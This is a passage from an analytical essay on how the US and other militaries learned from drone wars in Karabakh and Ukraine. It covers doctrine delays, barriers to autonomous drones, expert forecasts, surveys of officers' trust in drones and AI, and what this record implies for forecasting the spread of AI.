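Guidance on using small drones has lagged behind guidance on stopping them. At the end of March 2026, the Army was still finishing a manual on using small drones in combat. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control* (Braszko and Marvel, 2025) replaces a June 2005 handbook on sharing the airspace over a brigade. It describes the usual abbreviation for small drones, SUAS, as "not yet doctrinal".

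Creed's explanation is that the Army spent most of the previous year issuing drones and learning to use them, and could write better doctrine once units had experience. The Army used to spend years on a manual, but it now lets soldiers try new drones and revises the guidance as they learn. A missing manual is therefore weak evidence that the Army doubts a weapon. The Pentagon promised orders for 30,000 FPV drones while the manual on small drones was still a draft.

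### The October 1973 war

Armies at peace have long studied other people's wars. In 1855 Jefferson Davis, then US secretary of war, sent three officers to gather lessons from the Crimean War, and both sides later drew on them in the American Civil War, according to *Innovation and Adaptation Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War*, a US Army War College article. McConville drew his comparison with the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. That war led General Don Starry and other senior officers to rethink how they would fight the Soviet Union, which resulted in the AirLand Battle doctrine. McConville credited that doctrine with the quick liberation of Kuwait in 1991.

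McConville's summary makes the learning look more direct than it was. The Army published a new edition of its operations manual, then called FM 100-5, in 1976. *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, a retired Special Forces colonel's commentary on the latest manual (Maxwell, 2025), places the first use of the term "Air-Land Battle" in the 1976 edition, in a chapter on joint procedures. New editions followed in 1982 and 1986, so the 1976 text was not the Army's final conclusion from the war.

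Kuwait was also an imperfect test of what the Army had learned. Starry and his colleagues were preparing to fight the Soviet army, and Iraq's was much weaker. As with the drone victories over weak air defences, success in Kuwait provides little evidence of how the doctrine would have worked against the Soviets.

The intervals below run from the start of each war to the text that followed. They do not prove that the war prompted the text.

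| War | US Army text | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Operations manual, 1976 | About 3 years |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Operations manual with a case study of the war, October 2022 | 2 years |
| Ukraine | Counter-drone manual, August 2023 | 17 months |
| Ukraine | Operations manual with guidance on drones, March 2025 | 3 years |
| Ukraine | Manual on employing small drones, unfinished in March 2026 | More than 4 years |

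Lessons from a foreign war normally seem to take two to three years to reach the Army's main manual, and there is little sign that the pace has changed since the 1970s. The Army has not always updated its doctrine faster during its own wars. Steckler notes that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine.

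### Separate forces for drones

Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024, about two years after the invasion and before the US Army had finished its manual. *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, from the US Defense Department's Irregular Warfare Center, reports that Ukraine has also put drone operations into every level of its other forces. A Ukrainian commander told the author in June 2024 that flying a drone was now as basic a skill for soldiers as shooting or driving. Russia then created its own drone force, with plans for 165,000 personnel.

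These are stronger signs of belief than a passage in a manual, because armies that are short of soldiers have to take the people from elsewhere. A separate branch also lets drone officers rise without leaving their speciality. Rosen, who traced military innovation to new paths of promotion, would expect this to matter a good deal. American drone operators lack this advantage. Steckler notes that in the US Army they are enlisted soldiers who earn less than the crews of piloted aircraft and still do the menial jobs that go with their rank.

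The Pentagon's changes have mostly been to the offices that buy and manage drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to create a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. The Autonomous Warfare Command he announced that autumn is closer to what Ukraine and Russia have done, but it may never receive its start-up money.

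### Helicopters and the Shadow drone

The US Army has also had trouble learning from its own success with drones. In Iraq in 2006 it paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Steckler reports that A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said 80 percent of missions succeeded with a single type of aircraft and as many as 95 percent with both. An Apache pilot in the same operation felt he was seeing "the future of warfare".

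Eight years later the Army began putting Shadow reconnaissance drones into Apache units, mainly to replace an old scout helicopter that it was retiring. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews were already too busy to deal with its technical problems. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed.

The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme.

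Army officers had drawn the wrong lesson from the 2006 task force in Iraq, which had mixed armed and unarmed drones, changed them constantly and chosen aircraft to suit each mission. The Army kept the pairing of drones with helicopters but treated the drone as an accessory. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, dismissed calls to invest in more drones because too many would "start taking away from manned platforms".

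Steckler criticises the military for resisting new methods and then, once it has adopted one, for continuing to use it even when it fails. This persistence makes doctrine harder to interpret, because a manual may still contain a belief that the units using it have already given up.

### Eight barriers between belief and use

Steckler sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones in the US military into eight overlapping groups. He draws on his service and on interviews with officials, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers. He also asks what would happen to each group in an all-out war with an equally powerful opponent such as China.

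| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | His expectation in a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Uncrewed ships are worse than people at spotting whales and dolphins | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Culture | The Army persisted with the Apache–Shadow pairing | Leaders would resist at first, then give way |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices split the purchase of Replicator's Switchblades | Procedures would speed up |
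| Politics | Congress has blocked the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an old reconnaissance drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | One manufacturer puts the cost of building drones in the United States at 100 times the cost elsewhere, because of limits on Chinese parts | Output would rise, but shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would persist |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Faster testing, with some minimum standard of safety |
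| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis | Difficult however urgent the war |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Some steps would speed up, but commanders would keep the decision to attack |

Only culture consists mainly of what soldiers believe. The other seven factors would slow an army even if its leaders were already convinced, so beliefs can change much faster than practice. A general may change their mind after watching a video, but the Army still needs parts, frequencies, trainers and rules of engagement. This fits adoption-capacity theory, in which the need to reorganise delays skilled use more than it delays purchases.

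Steckler's forecast for a major war rests on a few precedents. After Pearl Harbor, the United States set up the War Production Board within weeks and gave it broad authority over industry. In Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. They set aside their doubts when they needed the drones to hold the front.

Steckler also cites less encouraging precedents. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. It agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first arrived in August 2024 and Ukraine needed several more months to use them consistently. The delay came even though Ukraine was fighting for its survival and the F-16 was a proven aircraft. American wars are usually overseas, so American institutions would probably be under less pressure unless the enemy were as dangerous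 as he assumes.

Militaries can field new equipment quickly when it requires little change in the rest of the force. SpektreWorks, the small company that makes the LUCAS attack drone, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. Replicator, by contrast, gave units drones without new doctrine on how to use them.

Training is the clearest gap. The US Army's course in attacking with small drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marines' courses last from two to fifteen days. Ukraine has more than 30 training centres and trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. If Ukrainian soldiers are right that a pilot needs three months, the American courses can teach people to fly a drone, but few graduates could hit many targets under jamming.

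In its statement on the 2027 defence bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the military was slow to apply battlefield lessons to training and doctrine. The complaint about doctrine is only partly justified. The Army revised both its main manual and its counter-drone manual in 2025, but was slow to write guidance on using small drones. The criticism of training is easier to defend.

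### When delay is useful

Steckler would keep some of the barriers. He wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight, because soldiers will not use weapons they distrust and may die if they rely on bad ones. The military rushed the M-16 rifle into service in Vietnam, where it often failed Marines in combat. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and the Army lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Replicator bought the Switchblade quickly, but its makers had not tested it well enough against jamming, and it did poorly in Ukraine.

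In a May 2025 memorandum, the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Two former directors of testing warned that troops might get "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

Ukraine's experience is the best argument on the other side. Before 2022, testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years, and it now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side did not worry about failures: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works for a cheap drone with a pilot, who will notice that it has failed and can pick up another. When a weapon that chooses its own targets fails, the first visible error may be an attack on the wrong people.

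Legal review and a commander's approval also take time. Steckler accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile headed for a city. He opposes it for attacks that require someone to weigh harm to civilians, and argues that automating these carelessly would make wars easier to start and harder to control. He also mentions the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 175 children and teachers and is under formal investigation. He does not claim that AI caused it, but the case shows what is at stake when an army chooses targets faster.

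Waiting also gives an army time to learn which lessons of the drone wars still hold after the enemy responds. An army that had rewritten its doctrine around the TB2 in 2021 would have needed to rewrite it again by the end of 2022, when Russian defences had largely driven the aircraft from the front. Two years of mock battles led the Marines to keep 65 to 100 people in each infantry battalion whom their first plan would have cut.

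Waiting can also be deadly. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and Steckler attributes the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and Marines to the years of delay that followed. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for defences against drones than for drones used to attack. An army that prepares too early for enemy drones wastes some money and training, but one that reorganises around the wrong drone may give up infantry and artillery it needs.

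## What analysts predicted and what officers believed

An army may take years to record its view of a weapon. Analysts publish signed, dated forecasts within days, so anyone can check them later. Officers' private opinions are harder to find out. A few researchers have asked officers directly, but mostly about trust in drones and AI rather than about foreign wars.

### Two forecasts from 2016

In 2016 many commentators expected cheap drones to spread quickly and upset the balance of power. That April, in The Diplomat article *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli predicted instead that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate". In another article for The Diplomat, they wrote that only the richest and most advanced countries would be able to use drones well enough to affect the global distribution of military power.

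Gilli and Gilli based their argument on what a drone needs besides the aircraft. By their figures, a single Reaper or Global Hawk takes 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. Human error caused about 40 percent of American drone accidents, even though the United States had the most experience. Most countries had no communications satellites and could not fly a drone much beyond 100 kilometres. Iraq's first armed drone strike had killed Iraqi soldiers by mistake. They also thought that analysts exaggerated Turkey's progress, since Turkey had not yet built an equivalent of the Predator and was trying to buy Reapers.

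The prediction about drone strikes was wrong. Four and a half years later, Azerbaijan won a war with the help of Turkish drones, and Turkey has since supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones.

The reasons behind the prediction were mostly sound, as Iraq's grounded CH-4s and Niger's wait for trained crews showed. The satellite problem was also real, since the TB2 cannot fly far from its control station. But Azerbaijan did not need long range in Nagorno-Karabakh, and many other buyers wanted to watch a border or fight rebels at home. Gilli and Gilli had measured other countries against the American practice of flying drones on the far side of the world, which few buyers needed to do.

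Their claim about the global distribution of power is partly defensible, since the TB2 has changed some regional wars without changing which countries are great powers. They did not limit their sentence about drone strikes in this way. By 2022, writing with Calcara, they were making a different argument, that drones do badly against skilled defenders, whoever flies them.

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann judged six uses of drones separately in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (December 2016). They thought drones would help governments hunt terrorists but would have "a minimal impact on interstate relations", because air defences easily shoot down aircraft that fly low and slowly. They expected larger effects inside countries, where an autocrat who fears that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd would need only a few loyal drone operators. Armed groups could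 send small explosive drones instead of suicide bombers, and the Islamic State had killed two Kurdish soldiers with one in October 2016.

The forecast about armed groups has held up well. Hezbollah and the Houthis now have Iranian loitering munitions. The forecast about autocrats is harder to assess. Horowitz's later statistical work found that non-democracies became more likely to acquire armed drones after 2010, but a government that buys drones may never use them against its own people.

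Horowitz and colleagues had forecast that air defences would limit drones in wars between states. The forecast failed in Nagorno-Karabakh, but air defences did limit the TB2 in Ukraine from mid-2022. They had wrongly assumed that a state at war would have working air defences. They knew that drones did well in places without them, such as Gaza and Yemen, but did not foresee that an army with dozens of missile launchers could be almost as exposed.

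They also limited the forecast to the drones of the time and named three developments that could overturn it: swarms, stealth and speed. Drones changed the war in Ukraine mainly because they were cheap enough for armies to lose by the thousand. Low price was not on the list, although the point about swarms of small drones came close. Horowitz later helped to run Replicator, but this does not show that he changed his mind, because it fits his 2016 caveat about future drones.

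The war with Iran complicates the argument about vulnerability. Iranian air defences shot down American Reapers, as the 2016 forecast implied they would. Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Highlights the Value of Unmanned Aircraft* counts the losses in the Reaper's favour, because commanders can send it on missions too dangerous for a crewed aircraft. An American air force magazine is not neutral about American aircraft, but Tripoli's successful campaign, in which it lost many TB2s, supports the same view.

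### Karabakh as a "game-changer"

On 15 November 2020, within a week of the truce, the Washington Times (2020) called drones a "game-changer" and reported that specialists expected "a mad dash by nations big and small, rich and poor" to buy advanced weapons. The specialists were right about the rush, and TB2 contracts jumped over the next two years. But the TB2 was an ordinary aircraft, not the kind of advanced weapon they had expected countries to buy.

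On 21 December, Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, published the best-known dissent. In *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, he called the drones "an evolution more so than a revolution in the applications of airpower" (Kofman, 2020). He thought the war had confirmed the old lesson that aircraft can devastate a ground force with poor air defences. The change was that small and middling powers could now afford to do it.

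Kofman qualified his forecasts, warning against applying the lessons to Russia or China, whose air defences were denser and shared data. About a year and a half later, Russian defences drove the TB2 away from the front. He expected defences to catch up with drones eventually, and they have done so with the TB2 but not with FPV drones. He also predicted that cheap sensors would make it harder to hide and to win by rapid manoeuvre, and that armies would have to accept heavier losses. These predictions, made more than a year before the invasion, fairly describe the front in Ukraine since 2023.

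He is also one of the few analysts to have published a correction. He had expected the mountains to help the Armenians, and perhaps to allow them to fight to a stalemate, but later wrote that this view had been "proven incorrect". He attributed the defeat to the Armenians' failure to adapt "in almost every respect" in the four years after Azerbaijan used loitering munitions against them in 2016. During that time they even bought old Osa missile systems second-hand from Jordan. Unlike foreign observers, the Armenians had been attacked themselves, and they still did not learn from it.

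John Antal, a military writer and retired US Army officer, made the boldest claim in April 2021, when he wrote in European Security & Defence that the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war was the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons". He said the TB2 and the Harop had dominated the fighting and compared the war's importance with that of the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war. He held to this view in a book on the war the next year.

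Antal overstated some of his evidence. He wrote that videos confirmed drones had destroyed as many as 185 tanks, 182 artillery guns and 450 other vehicles, among other equipment. His categories total 1,025 items, almost twice the 563 that Hecht could attribute to drones from photographs. Oryx attributes only 98 tank losses to drones. Antal probably counted all the Armenian losses shown on film, whatever caused them. His total is close to the "more than 1,000" that Senator Rounds cited at a hearing five years later, so a figure like Antal's may have reached the Senate and remained in use there.

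Antal qualified his headline claim. He wrote that Azerbaijan's victory was "not extraordinary", because the country had outspent Armenia six to one and had Turkey's support, and that bad weather or better air defences could have worked against the drones. If Azerbaijan was likely to win anyway, its victory adds little to the case that drones win wars, as in the earlier Bayesian example. Antal could still be right that drones determined how Azerbaijan won.

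His comparison with 1973 has not held up. The US Army credits the 1973 war with the doctrine and the five major weapons it still relies on, including the M1 tank and the Patriot missile, although it had begun work on several of them before the war. Karabakh became a case study in the 2022 manual, but the war in Ukraine then displaced it. Kofman had written that Karabakh was "no 1973" but would do until a more defining war came along, which happened 14 months later in Ukraine.

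### The dispute over revolution

The war in Ukraine gave both camps new evidence. Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan (2024), retired generals from the US Air Force and the Australian Army, made the case for a revolution in warfare in a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. Armies adopt new technology all the time, they wrote, but occasionally one "forces a disruptive shift in how wars are started, fought and ended". They wrote that uncrewed systems appeared to be such a technology, and that soldiers were already judging risk, cost and authority differently because of them.

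The evidence for this view has grown since February 2024. By most estimates, drones now cause well over half of Russian casualties. Ukraine and Russia have each created a separate drone force, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars.

Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel and one of the sceptics, defines a revolution in military affairs strictly. It needs a new technology, new ideas for using it and a reorganised force, which together must give one side a large advantage over a particular enemy. Such revolutions are rare. He cites the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, who counted ten since the fourteenth century, and Biddle, who listed inventions whose effect on war military thinkers had overestimated: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Since neither side in Ukraine has broken through the other's defences,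 Greenwood concludes that drones have not caused such a revolution.

The two camps disagree partly about what counts as a revolution. Ukraine and Russia adopted small drones at nearly the same time, so neither could keep an advantage for long. Under Greenwood's definition, a weapon that both sides adopt together cannot produce a revolution, however much it changes the fighting, but under Hinote and Ryan's it can. The sceptics also set a high standard, since their list of overestimated inventions includes the machine gun and the atom bomb.

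In a piece for the Modern War Institute at West Point, published after mid-2025, the former Hungarian special forces officer Sandor Fabian made a broader sceptical case. He accepts that drones are indispensable but thinks people mistake success in single engagements for success in war. He blames much of this confusion on videos, which mostly show successful strikes, and would rather judge drones by sorties, success rates, maintenance and training. He also doubts that drones are as cheap as they look, since a military must keep supplying thousands a day, along with pilots, batteries and spare parts.

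Fabian's claim that drones do not hold defensive lines can be tested. Amos Fox, whom Greenwood cites, considered drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars for a similar reason. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 consecutive days in late 2025. Ukraine used them partly because its front-line units had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. If ground robots count as drones, then drones can hold at least a few positions, though this does not show that they can hold a whole front.

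Fabian also expects defences to catch up, as they did with earlier weapons. Because he gives no date, his forecast can never be proved wrong, which makes it less useful to a ministry that must decide what to buy this year.

The sceptics have a stronger case about other theatres. Greenwood draws on the historian Lawrence Freedman, who argued that drones have succeeded in Ukraine in large part because the front lines barely move. The head of the Pentagon's FPV programme has conceded that these drones are unsuitable for many missions in the Pacific.

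After the Gulf War of 1991, American technologists expected high technology to make wars fast and uncrewed machines to take over the risks that soldiers faced. Few people now defend that forecast. According to a Hoover Institution essay, drones in Ukraine have made the fighting closer, slower and bloodier. A specialist quoted by The Washington Times in 2020 worried that drones might make war more palatable by distancing militaries from suffering. They have instead brought suffering closer to infantry in Ukraine, who have drones overhead day and night.

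Greenwood concludes that everyone, himself included, may be wrong, and advises people to doubt any "war winner" until the war is over, but ministries cannot always wait that long. The analysts whose forecasts held up best, such as Kofman, explained what a drone victory depended on, so their readers could tell when a new war met the same conditions.

### The record of long-range forecasts

A few articles about drones are too small a sample to show how well experts predict weapons in general. Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, tested a larger set in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They looked for publications from the 1990s that described war in 2020 and kept five that were specific enough to check: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the Army's own study of its future, and a 1991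 thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer.

Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements from these forecasts, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be available if research succeeds" became "X will be available". Ten senior Army scientists then scored statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), producing 637 assessments. A technology counted as real if any country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave more weight to the best-informed experts.

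The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about weapons and vehicles:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

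The 38 statements about information averaged 0.87 and the 43 others 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it comes from the choice of statements. At most seven of the nine statements in the lowest-scoring group could have come true, because two pairs contradict each other. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on aircraft, while others expected aircraft to shoot each other down with lasers. Forecasters also contradicted each other about electromagnetic guns.

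Kott and Perconti's test was also easier than it sounds. A technology only had to arrive by 2020, so one that arrived in 2001 scored as well as one that arrived in 2019. In another study of technology forecasts, an event could miss the predicted year by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length, and the success rate was only 14 percent for horizons of 11 years or more. Kott and Perconti also assessed the forecasts two years before the 2020 deadline, and they worked for an institution with a stake in long-range research.

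They point out a more serious limit, that they scored only what the forecasters had predicted and did not look for important technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten technologies but missed the one that decided the next war would get a perfect score.

One of the 81 statements is directly about drones. Three of the five sources expected swarms of armed drones or loitering munitions to destroy many ground targets by 2020. At least part of this was easy to foresee, since the Harpy had flown in 1989. It was much harder to predict who would want the weapon, and when. Two decades after analysts had described it in print, most governments still showed little interest in buying it.

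*Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, 2019) cites an estimate that the drone market would grow from about $6 billion in 2015 to about $12 billion in 2025, or roughly 7 percent a year. That forecast was probably much too low. An exact check would need a 2025 total that counts the same kinds of sale, but a rough one is possible. Baykar exported $2.2 billion in 2025, and Israel signed about $3.1 billion in drone export agreements in 2022. If the 4.5 million drones that Ukraine reportedly made in 2025 cost only $500 each, they were worth another $2.25 billion. Together these come to about $7.5 billion, before counting any drones that American, Chinese or Russian forces bought at home. The Pentagon alone asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2025, though that category covers more than aircraft. Nobody could have predicted the right number in 2015 by extending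 the trend, because the largest new customer was Ukraine, which was fighting for its survival.

### What soldiers and officers say they trust

Analysts' articles show what people outside the armed forces think. The most-cited evidence on the views of people who would have to rely on drones in combat comes from Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who questioned about 450 American troops in 2014 and early 2015. The respondents were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them. When asked to imagine enemies close by and a high risk of hitting friendly troops, almost 90 percent preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone.

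*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) separates confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Experience seemed to have little effect on either. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly from those who had not. Nor did those who had used drones for more than the average 20 percent of their strikes, although they liked drones slightly more.

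The largest difference was among controllers who had more contact than average with drone crews. Their preference for drones was about double that of the others. This difference fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.11), and in a sample this size the true effect could be sizeable or zero. Controllers rarely met crews in person, doing so before 12 percent of strikes by crewed aircraft and 6 percent of strikes by drones.

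If this is right, even first-hand experience of a weapon changes opinions slowly, and a video from someone else's war should change them less. But the survey recruited people through referrals from earlier respondents, so its sample may not represent all controllers. It also predates the heaviest fighting against the Islamic State.

Nine authors, including senior Predator and Reaper pilots, objected strongly in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that joint fires observers are not certified to control strikes, and that about half of the Marine controllers were themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft. The paper compared the survey with one about aircraft carriers conducted in 1940 and published in 1944. It also cited what controllers did during the battle for Sirte in Libya, where more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes supported troops so close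 to the target that they were in danger themselves, sometimes within 25 metres.

These figures show that controllers were willing to use drones, which is how Macdonald and Schneider define trust, but not that controllers preferred them. A controller under fire uses whatever aircraft is overhead, and Reapers stay overhead for a long time. Anderson and colleagues note that Predators and Reapers carried out about 7 percent of strikes against the Islamic State in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016, while flying a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region. That rise is small, but crews also used the drones to find targets for other aircraft.

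Another reply to the survey, from CNAS (2018), traced part of the distrust to the narrow "soda straw" view that drone cameras gave their pilots and predicted that better drones would solve much of the problem. The simplest way to test this prediction would be to ask a new group of controllers the original questions, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Trust in AI

Horowitz returned to the question of trust with Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), they ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, described as thoroughly tested or still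 in testing. The advice was sometimes wrong. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time.

How often people followed the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI, and the relationship was not a straight line:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Answers to quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
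| Experience of coding or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little knowledge relied on the algorithm most. Reliance rose most steeply among those who had heard about AI from the news or from friends, much as most people abroad learn about a weapon. But the researchers randomly assigned the advice, not the knowledge, so people who follow the news may differ in other ways. Switching is also an imperfect sign of excessive trust, because someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Describing the algorithm as thoroughly tested made surprisingly little difference, with people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch.

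Horowitz and Kahn used members of the public because they saw no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). He used a conjoint experiment, in which each person judges several invented cases that differ at random in many features. In October 2023, students at the Army and Naval War Colleges read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI weapon against an equally strong opponent. The scenarios varied in nine ways, including the weapon's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the regulations in force and who else had the technology. The officers rated their trust on a five-step scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

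Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust, which averaged 0.70 for the most precise weapon and 0.59 for the least precise, a gap of less than half a step on the original scale. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when a person kept some control and international rules applied. When Lushenko showed officers the same scenario twice, 87 percent of the answers matched, which suggests they took the task seriously.

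In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko emphasises that service members can be sceptical of AI, but his averages are less negative. Even the least precise weapon scored above the middle of the scale, so most officers seem to have trusted AI somewhat but to have wanted conditions attached.

Lushenko expected officers to trust AI more if China or Russia were also using it, but he does not report rivals' use among the considerations that shaped trust. This suggests that a rival's purchase alone would not persuade officers that a weapon works. It does not refute the theory that states copy weapons under threat, since an officer may distrust a weapon and still want it because an enemy has it.

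Other surveys leave the same question open. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys that asked students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 whether they find military uses of AI acceptable. Comparing the two rounds could show whether opinions changed during the war in Ukraine, but not which events caused the change. In Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and two colleagues describe an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Telling people about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries. Telling them whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect. Information about how a weapon might fail can therefore change opinions,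 at least among the public.

### The missing experiment

No published survey or experiment seems to have varied whether officers see another country's battlefield success. Lushenko came closest by varying how much the AI contributed to the mission, but the war was hypothetical and the weapon belonged to the officers' own country.

A study to fill this gap could use genuine film from a small war that few of the participants had followed, because almost every officer has already seen Karabakh and Ukraine. Researchers would first ask the officers how likely it is that cheap drones can beat a well-defended army, and how likely it is that they give a poor state useful air power. They would then assign each officer at random to one of four groups:

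| Group | What the officers see |
|---|---|
| Film | Edited videos of successful drone strikes |
| Film and record | The same videos, with a page on missed strikes, lost drones and the loser's air defences |
| Record only | The page without any film |
| Comparison | A film of the same length on an unrelated subject |

Afterwards the officers would answer the same questions again and divide a fixed budget among drones, air defence, armour and artillery. Researchers would repeat the questions six months later to see how much of the change had lasted.

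Researchers could test whether officers overreact by asking them for probabilities. Each officer would also estimate how likely such a victory would be if drones could beat strong defences, and how likely if they could not. Bayes' rule then gives how much that officer's opinion should have changed, which researchers could compare with the actual change. If vividness drives beliefs, the film should change opinions more than the written record does, even though the record contains more information. If officers mostly defend their own branch, tank officers and drone officers should divide the budget differently after watching the same film.

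The study would need about 100 officers in each group to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, assuming their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Four groups would require about 400 people, slightly fewer than Macdonald and Schneider questioned. Comparing branches would take perhaps four times as many.

Researchers could more cheaply ask every class at a war college the same questions each year, then compare the answers from before and after a war. A survey begun in 2016 would now have answers from before and after both the Karabakh war and Russia's success in driving the TB2 drone from the front.

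## What the drone record implies for forecasting the spread of AI

Forecasters of AI face much the same problem as the officers who watched the war in Karabakh. A company or government shows that its system can do something new, and outsiders have to judge how soon others will have the same capability and how much difference it will make. The drone record can help them only if AI is enough like a weapon, and two leading scholars of the subject doubt that it is.

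### The comparison with electricity

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people can build into many others, and so resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a missile or a tank. Image recognition, for example, can tag holiday photographs or help analysts search drone video. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also treats AI as a general-purpose technology. According to Steckler's summary of his work, a state gains a military advantage by spreading a technology widely, and inventing it is not enough.

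If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, no single event can show what it is worth. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, but nobody could have learned the value of electricity from one light bulb. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but American factories got most of the benefit of electric motors only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them. Some of the military benefit of such a technology is also indirect, because a richer economy can pay for a stronger force.

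The host of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, asked Horowitz which test result would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz said this was the wrong way to think about AI because it is "not a specific widget". He doubts there will be one moment when machines reach general human ability, partly because people stop calling something AI once it works. He also expects governments to lag behind the companies that make the breakthroughs.

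This is a good objection to forecasts about AI as a whole, but a weaker one to forecasts about one system doing one job. Electricity had no demonstration point, but the electric telegraph did, when Samuel Morse sent a message from Washington to Baltimore in 1844. Horowitz seems to accept the distinction. In the same interview, he called the software that lets soldiers learn to use attack drones much faster "a game changer", based on evidence from Ukraine.

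Some AI capabilities have had visible first successes of this kind. We can date at least part of the response to three of them, which involved a board game, a hacking tool and a system for choosing bombing targets.

### AlphaGo and China's national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many writers describe the plan as a response to the match. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that the defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

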